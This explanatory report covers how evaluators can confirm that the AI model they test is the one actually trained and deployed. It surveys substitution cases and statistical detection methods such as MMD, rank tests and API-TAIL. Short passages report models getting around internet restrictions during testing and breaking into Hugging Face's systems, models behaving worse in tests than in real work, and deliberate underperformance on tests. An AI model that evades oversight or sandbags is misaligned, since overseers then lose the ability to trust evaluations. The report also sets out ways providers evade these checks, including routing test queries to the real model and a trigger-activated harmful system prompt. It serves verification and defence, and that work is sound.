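# Ensuring that the AI model submitted for evaluation is the model actually trained and deployed

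## What is the substitution problem in AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it refuses to help someone make a nerve agent. The result applies only to the model the evaluator ran. The evaluator usually gets that model from its developer, the company or state under examination. The substitution problem is that the developer may have reasons to present a different model from the one it trained or uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observed that outside evaluations rested almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting as adversaries.

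Governments have since begun to rely on such tests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that directs federal agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues explored how the United States and China might check each other's safety commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

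Suppose two rival states agree not to put into service any model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Inspectors visit one state and test the model they are given on a simulated attack, and it gets stuck halfway. After the inspectors leave, the state goes back to using a stronger model. Real test results show how large a difference in capability such a swap could hide. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If a state had a model like Mythos Preview but gave inspectors one like Opus 4.6, they would reach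 a false conclusion about the state even though they had measured the model accurately.

### What a model consists of

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months to improve the predictions. Along the way the developer saves copies, called checkpoints. One training run therefore produces many models, which can share a name but differ in what they can do. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in 3 of 10 it finished another simulation that no model had completed before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the checkpoints reliably, but an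 inspector who tested only the older one would not have learned that Mythos Preview could complete the second simulation.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and could also use it to add or suppress a skill. Quantisation rounds a model's weights without further training. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits, so the rounded model can run on fewer chips. Rounding preserves much of a model's ability, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but slightly shifts the probabilities of its answers.

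Users almost always interact with a deployed system, in which the developer has wrapped the model's weights in other software. A system prompt puts standing instructions before whatever the user types. Tools let the model search the web or run programs, and filters block or rewrite some inputs and outputs. Sampling settings control how the software draws each word from the probabilities the model produces. One of them, temperature, controls how often it draws an unlikely word. Changing a single setting can change many outputs. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of a small open model from 0 to 0.7 and changed nothing else, and a third of its outputs on 120 tasks were different.

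### Two links that must both hold

A test result is informative about a developer's AI only if two links hold, and either can fail without the other. The training link holds if the evaluator tests the model that the declared training produced. The deployment link holds if the developer goes on to use the model that the evaluator tested.

A developer could declare a large training run, store the strong model it produced, and give the evaluator a weaker model from a smaller run. If the developer then serves the weaker model to the public, the deployment link holds because every answer the public gets comes from the tested weights. The training link fails because those weights did not come from the declared run, and the developer could deploy the stronger model at any time. Alternatively, a developer could submit the exact weights its declared run produced, then fine-tune them for cyber operations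 after the evaluation and use the modified version. In that case, the training link held during the test, but the deployment link broke once the developer put the modified weights into use.

"Deployed" has to include the developer's internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, although some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use long before release. Apollo Research tests models itself and argues for deeper access for evaluators like itself, but the point about timing holds regardless.

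For now, outsiders mostly rely on the developer's own reports to learn whether the tested model is the one that was trained and deployed. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should specify which tested versions were identical to the deployed model or, if none was, say so and estimate the difference in capability. This helps readers who trust the developer but does not protect against a developer that lies.

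### Kinds of substitution

The crudest substitute is a smaller model. Cai and colleagues, who study companies that sell access to models, give the example of a seller that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion version. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists older releases and models from another family as other typical cheap substitutes. A substitute doesn't always score worse. In one of the pairs that Su and colleagues tried, the substitute passed 100 per cent of the test tasks, while the declared model passed 92.8 per cent.

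A developer that wanted a low score could submit an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model developed the worrying skill. This substitution is harder to object to because the checkpoint did come from the declared training run and could arguably be called the same model.

A developer could also fine-tune a copy of the real weights until it fails at the tasks inspectors care about, and the copy may still closely resemble the original on everything else. Or the developer could submit the model with its safeguards in place, then train them away before using it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an evaluator may want to know whether a model is open to misuse because someone fine-tuned its safeguards away or because the safeguards were never good enough. Observing the model's behaviour will not always be enough to tell which.

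Whether a quantised version counts as a substitute depends on what the developer claimed. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to check which model a coding service runs, treats changes to sampling settings, system prompt, context and numerical precision as legitimate. It counts as substitutions models from another family, further-trained versions, quantised versions and merges, which blend the weights of two models. Quantisation lowers numerical precision, so a lower-precision model can apparently fall into either category, and a useful claim has to state which precision it covers.

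A substitution can also change the system around the weights while the weights stay the same. Su and colleagues added a harmful instruction to a model's system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary test tasks, the altered system made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 prompts that contained the trigger, 81 per cent of its outputs were harmful, against 13 per cent on the ordinary tasks. An evaluator who compared only the weights would have found nothing wrong, because the weights had not changed.

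Finally, a provider can route only some requests to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and writes it as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is that of the substitute, and ε is the share of requests sent to the substitute, with ε = 1 meaning complete substitution. When ε is 0.05, the chance that twenty random queries all miss the substitute is about 36% (0.95²⁰), and even an answer from the substitute may look ordinary. The provider may also recognise test questions and send them to the real model, in which case asking more of them does not help. *Trust from afar*, a study of remote checks on models, concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a switch at the moment of the audit.

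Routing requests to another model can be honest, depending mostly on whether the developer discloses it. Anthropic tells users that its Fable 5 and 5.1 models visibly pass requests about offensive cyber techniques, and many about biology, to its Opus models. An evaluator who overlooks disclosed routing can still score the wrong model. The commentator Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, describes a debugging test on which Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, largely because nine of the twelve tasks never reached it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, a policy it withdrew in June 2026.

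### Who substitutes, and why

A developer's incentive to swap models depends on how the test result will be used. If the test is used to enforce a limit, the developer wants its model to look weak. If a good score brings customers or permission to release, the developer wants its model to look stronger or safer than it is, and shows the evaluator a better or more carefully guarded model than users will get. The two motives can mix. Baker and colleagues consider a treaty rule under which countries promise to share their best models with each other. A state that wanted to keep its lead would share its second-best model and call it the best, and checking that the shared answers come from the named model would not expose this.

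Sellers of model access have a plainer motive for substitution, since small models cost less to run. Some swaps are not meant to deceive. Cai and colleagues mention providers that shift requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded.

A profit-seeking vendor and a state that breaks a treaty are very different opponents. The vendor saves money only when it gives customers answers from a cheaper model, so customers can sample the substitute through the public service. Substituting rarely makes detection harder, and *API-TAIL* identifies small shares as the hard case for this reason. But the vendor then saves less, and anything it spends on concealment reduces those savings further. If anyone can download the advertised model, a suspicious customer can also run a trusted copy of it, called a reference copy, and compare the answers.

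A state could run its strong model on a military network that no customer uses, while serving the public the model it declared. Baker and colleagues give this as one reason why checking public products is not enough, and they therefore require evidence that there is no large undeclared use of AI chips, in known or hidden data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the worst-case assumption that the state owns the hardware under inspection, acts in concert with all its domestic companies, and can rehearse an attack on a replica of the inspection equipment until the attack works reliably.

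Such a state is vulnerable because it wants to stay in the treaty and so must avoid being caught. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough. Repeated cheating also raises the risk of discovery. If each violation has an independent 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of a hundred violations is about 87 per cent. But the calculation applies only to activity that leaves records to sample, and a model on a hidden cluster leaves none. It also depends on everyone being able to recognise a violation. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from a hardware fault or a software bug, which a cheating state could use as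 an excuse. An honest state might also fear being wrongly accused because of such an error.

### Identity and validity

An evaluator can be certain of having the right model (identity) and still not know whether the test measures what matters (validity). Baker and colleagues separate these questions by asking, for every declared use of AI, whether the declaration is accurate and then whether the declared thing has the required properties. Scher and Thiergart make a similar distinction between authentic evaluations and effective ones.

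AISI's tests show that an evaluation can fall short on validity even when it tests the right model. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking such systems because it had got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. The same model can also behave differently in testing and in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results considerably.

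Good marks are poor evidence of which system produced the answers, because a different system can also give acceptable ones. Su and colleagues altered one component of a system at a time, sometimes the model itself, and used an AI judge to grade the outputs. The judge passed 94.1 per cent of the altered systems' outputs and 99.7 per cent of the original's. The researchers had designed the alterations to keep the answers acceptable, so the high pass rate does not mean the judge graded poorly.

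Deliberate underperformance can occur with or without substitution. If a developer trains a special copy to do badly on tests and deploys the original, the evaluator has the wrong model. But a developer can also train a model to do badly under test and deploy those same weights, in which case the evaluator has the right model and the test fails to bring out its abilities. Both cases could produce the same scores, and a perfect identity check would detect only the first.

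## When have the tested and the released model differed?

The best-documented gaps between a tested and a released model involve companies rather than states. Meta entered a special version of a model in a public ranking, several developers gave safety testers unfinished models, and some companies ran the correct weights incorrectly. These cases show that developers have opportunities to substitute one model for another, and that honest errors can look much like substitution. They are not evidence that any state has deceived inspectors.

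### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by having people put a question to two of them and vote for the answer they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and a version of it took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranked version was a separate model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned to appeal to human voters. Many users assumed that it was the public version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then added the released version, and on 12 April The Decoder (2025) found it in 32nd place.

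A fall of thirty places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because the scores of neighbouring models are often very close, as The Decoder noted. LMArena's scores follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a 20-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model only about 53 per cent of the time. Even so, LMArena's result was accurate for the model it tested but did not describe the one that people could download.

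Users themselves noticed that the released model answered differently from the experimental version, whose expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

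Meta clearly meant to submit a special version, but nobody has shown that it meant to mislead. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the LMArena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". A careful reader could have worked out that the score belonged to another model, but most people don't read launch announcements that carefully, and Meta did not warn them that the freely available model might score differently.

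### Testers who receive earlier checkpoints

Safety testers need time before a release, so they often test a model that is still changing. In a survey of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The assessors included the US and UK AI safety institutes, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A launch candidate is the version a developer expects to release, so it is a much better guide to the released model than an early checkpoint.

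The practice predates o3. In 2024, OpenAI had more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, test GPT-4o. From March to late June, they worked with snapshots taken at different stages of training and safeguard development. They used an internal tool in the first three phases and tested the model in the iPhone app, with the software ordinary users would have around it, only in the fourth.

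*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading models have typically queried a checkpoint through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They see the model's answers but not the weights that produced them. Some tests used pre-release checkpoints, and others used variants without the usual safeguards. Testing the unguarded variants is useful because if a model refuses to discuss viruses, the evaluator learns little about its knowledge of them. But the results are misleading if someone reads them as a description of the released model.

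The developer didn't hide the difference in any of these examples. The difference can still matter, as with Mythos Preview, whose later checkpoint did better at simulated attacks. Late training could also lower a model's score, for instance if the developer spent the final weeks teaching it to refuse. An evaluator who has tested only an early checkpoint therefore can't assume that the released model is either more or less dangerous.

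Testing only the final checkpoint has the opposite weakness. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Some outside evaluators now have access to internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models during those two months. This access covers systems that the public never sees, but testing them cannot by itself confirm that they are each company's most capable.

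### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model known for tool calling (writing requests that other software carries out, such as a web search). The model behaved noticeably differently for customers of some hosts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a comparison by Moonshot in which some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version.

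That figure comes from coarse statistics about tool calling, so it does not mean that roughly a third of the answers were wrong, let alone that the hosts were running another model. The later results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public comparison of hosts, report separately whether a host's copy calls tools in the same situations as the reference and whether its calls follow the required format.

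Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. When the model is reasoning, Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed limit on how unlikely a sampled word can be. Some differences remained, including a stark contrast on one benchmark between Moonshot's service and other hosts. After testing many hosts, Moonshot concluded that such differences were widespread. It now offers hosts a set of tests, including long mathematics problems that reveal quantisation errors shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has an interest in finding fault with them, but it has published most of the tests and the hosts can run them too.

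A host could fail such a comparison while running the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models, and traced why its tool calls went wrong. Part of the cause was outdated chat templates, the small files that turn a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The engineer recommends using copies of Kimi K2 whose templates date from after a particular correction. A host that had downloaded the model before that correction could have got poor results from the genuine weights.

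Some hosts may also be cheating. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, a Hacker News discussion from April 2026, the operator of Glama, a service that passes requests on to AI providers, wrote that it had dropped all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". This is one operator's accusation, made without measurements, and it doesn't establish that any particular host cheated. A low similarity score doesn't prove cheating either, because an old template can lower the score, as can undisclosed quantization. Telling the two apart requires finer statistical tests of the answers or an inspection of the host's machines.

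### Anthropic's serving faults

A developer's own machines can also serve something other than what the developer intended. In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

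Users noticed the faults first. According to InfoQ (2025), their complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance, and Anthropic later admitted that it had missed the faults for too long. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September, more than a month after the faults began, and it declared the incident over on 17 September.

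There is no sign that Anthropic degraded the models on purpose. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers had no independent way to check this account. To them, an accidental fault and a cheaper model can both look like a run of bad answers.

The misrouting had much the same effect as dilution, with wrongly configured servers in place of a substitute model. In the worst hour, by Anthropic's count, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who sent twenty independent requests in that hour would have had about a 3 per cent chance (0.84²⁰) of missing the fault. On Amazon's cloud service, where the share peaked at 0.18 per cent, the chance would have been about 96 per cent. Real requests were not independent, because a wrong server that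 had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. One user could therefore get many bad answers while another got none. A tester who sends every question in one session, through one cloud service, could easily miss a fault of this kind, and would do better to spread the questions over different days, accounts and services.

### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Outsiders caught the Llama, Kimi and Claude problems because they could use the deployed models. They cannot do that with a model that only its developer uses. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside the companies, which gives them more ways to check which model they are testing. But the companies still supply the models and run the servers, and an evaluator who relies on those servers cannot independently prove that the tested weights are the ones in use.

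Anthropic has considerably expanded METR's access. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's report on the risk of its models taking harmful autonomous actions, it worked from drafts and additional non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

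People with that access could ask several employees which model runs where and compare the answers with internal records. To pass off a substitute, the company would have to make its employees' answers and its records support the same lie, which makes deception harder and riskier. Anthropic says the access has a broader purpose, which is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

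The public may have to take on trust what METR confirms for itself. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and report whether they depended significantly on the redacted material.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data. METR is to sample checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement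 learning run to date, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. This bears on whether the tested model is the one that was trained, because an assessor who sees a series of checkpoints alongside the records of the run has some chance of spotting one that does not belong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part of the programme, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access".

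In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the program falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support their criticism. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The terms include no procedure for confirming that the models supplied are the ones OpenAI runs elsewhere. They also bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so if it found that an internal model behaved very differently from the released one, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but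 not the public.

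## Can a tester recognise a model by its answers?

Most evaluators have less access than the teams now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can send questions to a deployed system and read its answers. If they also have a reference copy of the claimed model, they can ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

Two identical models will often give different answers to the same prompt, because the software draws words at random. The evaluator therefore has to compare distributions, meaning how likely each system is to give each possible answer. In this hypothesis test, the null hypothesis is that the distribution of the reference copy's answers, P, equals that of the deployed system's answers, Q. The evaluator rejects it only if the observed answers would be very unlikely if the two were equal.

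Such a test can flag an honest developer or miss a substitution. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest developer, and its power is the chance that it catches a substitution. A pass means little when the power is low, because a test with a power of 30 per cent passes 70 per cent of the substitutions it is meant to catch. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of developers tested. An evaluator who tests twenty honest developers at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of accusing at least one.

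### Names and writing styles

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, models stated their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A model cannot inspect its own weights, so its reply depends on its training data and its system prompt. A provider can write any name into the system prompt.

The official label may not reliably identify the model either. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through two routes in the same week. Eleven independent graders scored one route harmful on 57 per cent of the requests and the other on 12 per cent, and the gap remained when both routes returned the same version string. Different filters could produce such a gap as easily as different weights, but in either case a safety score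 from one route would not have applied to the other.

Writing style is a better clue. A text classifier, a program trained on labelled answers from known models, can guess which model wrote a new answer. Cai and colleagues found that classifiers could tell model families apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a model and its quantised copy. Families differ in vocabulary and formatting, while quantisation rounds a model's weights and leaves most of its style unchanged.

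Even across model families and sizes, a classifier that does well on average can fail badly on particular pairs of models. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three standard classifiers on short summaries that models wrote of their own reasoning, and limited each classifier to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On programming tasks, one of them, BERT, caught 66 per cent of substitutions on average but none for the hardest pair of models.

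### Comparing two batches of answers

An evaluator can also skip the guessing and measure how far apart two batches of answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The evaluator turns each answer into a list of numbers, known as features, and averages the features over each batch. The MMD is the distance between the two averages:

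MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the averages for answers from P and Q respectively. The simplest version has one feature for every possible answer, equal to 1 if the model gave that answer and 0 otherwise, so the averages are the shares of each answer. Suppose the evaluator asks a model to call a coin toss. The reference copy answers heads 70 per cent of the time and a substitute answers heads 30 per cent of the time. The shares differ by 0.4 for both heads and tails, so the squared MMD is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

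*AgentProv* (2026) applies this version to a model's choice of tools. A short list of tools allows few possible choices, so with enough samples the test will detect any difference in how often two models choose each tool. Long texts are harder to compare, because two answers of several hundred words are almost never identical even if the same model wrote both. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer measures that capture partial overlap. One of these, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, counts the positions at which two answers have different characters or tokens (words or fragments of words). The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if answers from different batches differ in significantly more places than answers from the same batch.

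Two batches of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, and a permutation test estimates by how much. The evaluator pools the answers, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and measures the distance again, repeating this many times. If P and Q are equal, the original distance should be typical of the distances from these random splits. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce a distance at least as large as the original, that is evidence that P and Q differ.

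In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin and Shah use permutation tests to monitor endpoints, the addresses at which a service answers requests. Their system regularly asks an endpoint the same questions and compares the answers with earlier ones. In controlled trials it detected changes of model family, version, quantisation and sampling settings. When they monitored one model at several hosts, the answers differed substantially between hosts, as Moonshot had found with Kimi K2. Some hosts were also much less stable than others.

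### Ranks and log probabilities

A provider can easily recognise a test that repeats the same questions many times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking the deployed system each question only once, worded as an ordinary user might word it. The evaluator then uses the reference copy to generate a set of answers to the same question, typically 100. The evaluator scores every answer by how highly the reference copy ranks the words in it, and notes where the deployed system's score falls among the 100.

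If the tested system and the reference copy run the same model in the same way, the tested system's answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so over many questions its answers should spread evenly. A substitute tends to pick words that the reference copy ranks lower, so its answers bunch towards one end. With a limited number of questions, the rank test detected quantisation, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution more reliably than earlier methods.

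Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words it chose and to a few alternatives. These numbers are much more informative than the words alone. Unfortunately the same weights can produce slightly different numbers on different machines, and even on repeated requests to the same service. Cai and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that this variation defeats log-probability methods in production. (If the provider cooperates, a tester can reduce the problem by fixing the random seed, so that both systems draw words in the same way.)

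*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method averages each token's log probability over repeated requests, which smooths out much of the variation. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, using a single token of output per request. But the method monitors an endpoint for changes over time, which is easier than identifying the model behind it. An endpoint that had served a substitute from the first day would look stable. The provider also supplies the log probabilities and could falsify them.

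### When only some requests go to the substitute

All these tests become much weaker under dilution. Cai and colleagues saw this loss of power in their experiments, and for the MMD the size of the loss is easy to derive. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute whose answers have the distribution R, the averages mix in the same proportions as the requests:

μ_Q = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R

Subtracting μ_P from both sides leaves μ_Q − μ_P = ε(μ_R − μ_P), and therefore

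MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R)

If the provider switches only a tenth of requests to another model, the squared discrepancy is a hundredth of what it would be under a complete substitution. In the coin example, the deployed system would say heads 66 per cent of the time instead of 70, and the squared MMD would fall from 0.32 to 0.0032. Chance variation in the measured value shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so the evaluator needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the switch equally reliably. If 200 answers were enough to expose a complete substitution, exposing a one-in-ten substitution would take about 20,000.

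Collecting more answers does not stop honest variation from being mistaken for cheating. Suppose an honest host runs the right model at a slightly different temperature, which makes the model answer heads 65 per cent of the time. Its squared distance from the reference copy is 0.005, which is more than the cheating host's 0.0032. Any threshold high enough to accept the honest host would also accept the cheating host.

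*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports the same problem in practice. The researchers adjusted an MMD test and a rank test so that neither would often flag a host for legitimate settings. When the provider switched a tenth of 200 requests, both tests had zero power. The MMD test also had zero power in a separate check that kept closer to its usual sampling, even when the provider switched a quarter of requests. TokenRhythm adapted these tests itself and was comparing them with its own method, so other researchers might get better results from them. Still, the coin example shows why a test of overall distance would have difficulty detecting this kind of partial switching.

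### Scoring answers one at a time

*API-TAIL* is designed to distinguish legitimate variation, such as a change of temperature, from the use of a substitute model for some answers. A change of temperature makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising, whereas a substitute adds a few very surprising ones. The method therefore scores each answer separately and counts the very surprising ones.

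To score an answer, the evaluator feeds it to the reference copy and works out how surprising each token is. The surprise at token t is s_t = −log q_t, where q_t is the probability that the reference copy gave to that token. Some surprise is normal, so the evaluator subtracts H_t, the average surprise to expect at that point. Adding up over the whole answer and dividing by the standard deviation gives the score:

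z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here σ_t² is the variance of the surprise at token t. An answer typical of the reference copy scores near 0. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, about one genuine answer in 740 would score above 3.

The evaluator does not know which temperature the host uses, so the evaluator tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores in the batch average closest to zero. This removes most of the shift in scores that legitimate settings cause. The evaluator then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties for repetition and a default system prompt. They chose a threshold that none of these configurations would exceed in more than about 5 per cent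 of audits. The threshold was between 5 and 8 such answers in 200.

Counting odd answers works better than averaging when the provider switches only some requests to a substitute model. If it switches a tenth of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the substitute. If half of those score above 3, the count of odd answers reaches 10 and the provider fails the test. Halving the share of switched requests halves the number of odd answers but cuts the squared MMD to a quarter.

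The researchers collected nearly 144,000 answers from commercial services. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, which served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. They then simulated cheating by mixing real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. When a tenth of the answers to 200 requests were switched, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. One audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip.

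How well the test worked depended strongly on how closely the substitute resembled the claimed model. When the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, *API-TAIL* had the following power against different substitutes, again with a tenth of 200 requests switched:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
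| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last row is the most troubling for an evaluator. Even with 400 requests, a quarter of them switched, the test detected the developer's own copy of the previous release only 7 per cent of the time on long answers, compared with 100 per cent for the outside host's copy of the same release. A detection rate measured on one copy of a substitute may therefore not apply to another. If a previous release can go undetected, then presumably so could an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, which may be even more similar to the current model.

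The test was also poor at finding quantised models. Hosts that served 4-bit weights passed nearly every time on short answers, partly because the researchers had counted some low-precision versions as legitimate configurations. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 per cent of short-answer audits. An evaluator who accepts more configurations will wrongly flag fewer honest hosts but make it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

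Cai and colleagues called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" because tests on text needed many queries and failed against subtle substitutions. *API-TAIL* has since greatly reduced the number of queries needed for models whose weights are public, but subtle substitutions remain a problem.

### Planted fingerprints

The tests so far depend on natural fingerprints, patterns that training leaves in a model's answers by accident. An auditor can also add a fingerprint deliberately. Zhang and colleagues add theirs to reasoning summaries, the short accounts of a model's reasoning that some services show next to the answer.

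The auditor uses a secret key to pick a list of words for each model, about 30 per cent of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between the lists. Nobody without the key knows which words are listed. The auditor trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights that makes the model favour its listed words when it writes a summary. The provider switches the adapter on for summaries and off for answers, so the quality of the answers hardly changes. To check a published summary, the auditor counts the listed words and compares the total with the claimed model's usual count.

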